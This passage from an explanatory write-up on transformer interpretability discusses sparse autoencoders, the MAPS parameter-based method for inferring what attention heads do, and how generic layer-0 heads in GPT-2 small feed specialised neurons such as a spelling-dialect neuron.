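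Sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features in early layers too. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports a brief inspection of 30 features in each of the model's twelve layers. Most of the active features were interpretable, often more than 80 percent. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used such features to estimate that about 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small perform two or more tasks. The estimate used only the ten most prominent features of each head, so it doesn't show that any of the remaining heads performs only one task.

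Counting features can also overstate how many jobs a generic head does. A head that copies the previous token might have one output feature for "New", another for "these" and a third for an opening bracket. These features look unrelated, but one rule produces them all. Training an autoencoder on the queries and keys helps separate the attention rule from the copied content. For a previous-token head in layer 0 of a two-layer model, almost every query and key feature corresponded to one position in the text, and only about ten didn't depend on position.

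### Reading functions from the output weights

MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS) requires neither text nor training. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, calculate a score for every pair of tokens:

$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U$$

*E* contains the token vectors, and the matrix *U* converts the final state into scores. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how much the head would raise the score of "Paris" by attending to "France".

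They first tested twenty known relations, such as country to capital. Removing the heads that scored highest on the country-to-capital relation lowered Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97 percent to zero. Removing random heads lowered it only to 95 percent, and performance on control tasks hardly changed. They then used GPT-4o to look for a pattern in each head's most prominent mappings. It described one for 62 percent of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was between 60 and 96 percent in the middle and upper layers, and between 20 and 60 percent in the early and last layers. A human study found that in 80 percent of cases GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern.

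The low rate in early layers implies that fewer early heads directly promote recognisable sets of tokens, but the unnamed heads may still be important or specialised. *M* describes a head's direct effect on the final scores, and Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers instead compute general-purpose features for later layers to use. The example head's direct route to the scores accounts for only 0.1 of its effect on "keys", so MAPS might well find no pattern in it. The method also can't express features such as absolute position, because a position isn't a pair of tokens.

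MAPS can't distinguish claims A and B because it uses only the output-value matrix and doesn't account for where the head attends. If *M* linked "these" to plural nouns and "this" to singular ones, that would still be good evidence that the head carries grammatical number, but the head could find those words by either rule.

Context can also change a head's function in ways you can't see from its output weights. In Llama-3.1 8B, the MAPS scores for linking a word to its last letter correlated at 0.67 with the heads' outputs when each head attended only to the word. With normal attention, the correlation fell to 0.36.

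The evidence on how model size affects polysemanticity is mixed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* suggests that larger models fit more functions into each head. Elhelo and Geva found nearly the opposite. Among the heads they could classify, the share with relations from more than one category was 38 percent in GPT-2 xl, 20 percent in both Pythia models and 11 percent in Llama-3.1 70B. But they tested the same twenty relations in every model, and a larger model has more heads to divide them among. It may also perform many operations they didn't test. Most of the heads they classified were in the middle and upper layers, so the trend may not hold for early heads.

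### Generic heads with specialised readers

A generic head can also seem to have many specialised functions because different neurons use the same output in different ways. Gibson found such a case in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. Six heads there (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have positional kernels that decay slowly, so each produces a weighted average of much of the preceding text. He combined them to estimate how the text affects neuron *n* in the same layer's MLP:

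$$\text{input from context} \approx \sum_i \text{kernel}_i \times c_n(x_i)$$

Here $c_n(x_i)$ is the amount that the token at position *i* adds to or subtracts from the neuron's input. It comes from the weights and a single calibration text. The text is needed because the softmax divides each head's attention by a total that depends on the other tokens. That total stays fairly stable when a head spreads its attention widely, so the total from one text can be used for others.

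"Favour", "colour" and "centre" strongly raise neuron 704's input, while "favor", "color" and "center" strongly lower it, so Gibson describes the neuron as separating Commonwealth from American English. It had not activated on the calibration text, so he found it without any example of activating text. Spelling may not be the whole explanation, because "London" and "BBC" also raise the neuron's input and "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. Testing the neuron on an article about London in American spelling would help separate the effects of dialect and place.

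Other neurons use the same six heads to detect astronomy, religious texts and computer code. Across 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the estimated and true contributions was 0.95. The estimate was less accurate for the Bible, where the frequency of words like "the" and "of" is unusual.

These heads average over the text in the same way for each task, and the specialisation is in the neurons that read the result. If we ablated the heads and tested only British spelling, we might mistake them for dialect heads, and if we tested only texts about planets, for astronomy heads. The specialisation in the neurons may be one reason why Li and Subramani found neuron circuits much more task-specific than circuits of heads and MLP blocks.

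The example head could work the same way. It carries the previous token's grammatical number along with other information, and a neuron at "old" might respond only to the number. To test this, we could path-patch the head's output into that neuron alone and see whether the preference for "keys" changes. If it does, "plural-noun neuron" might be a fair label, but we would have no new reason to call the head a determiner head.
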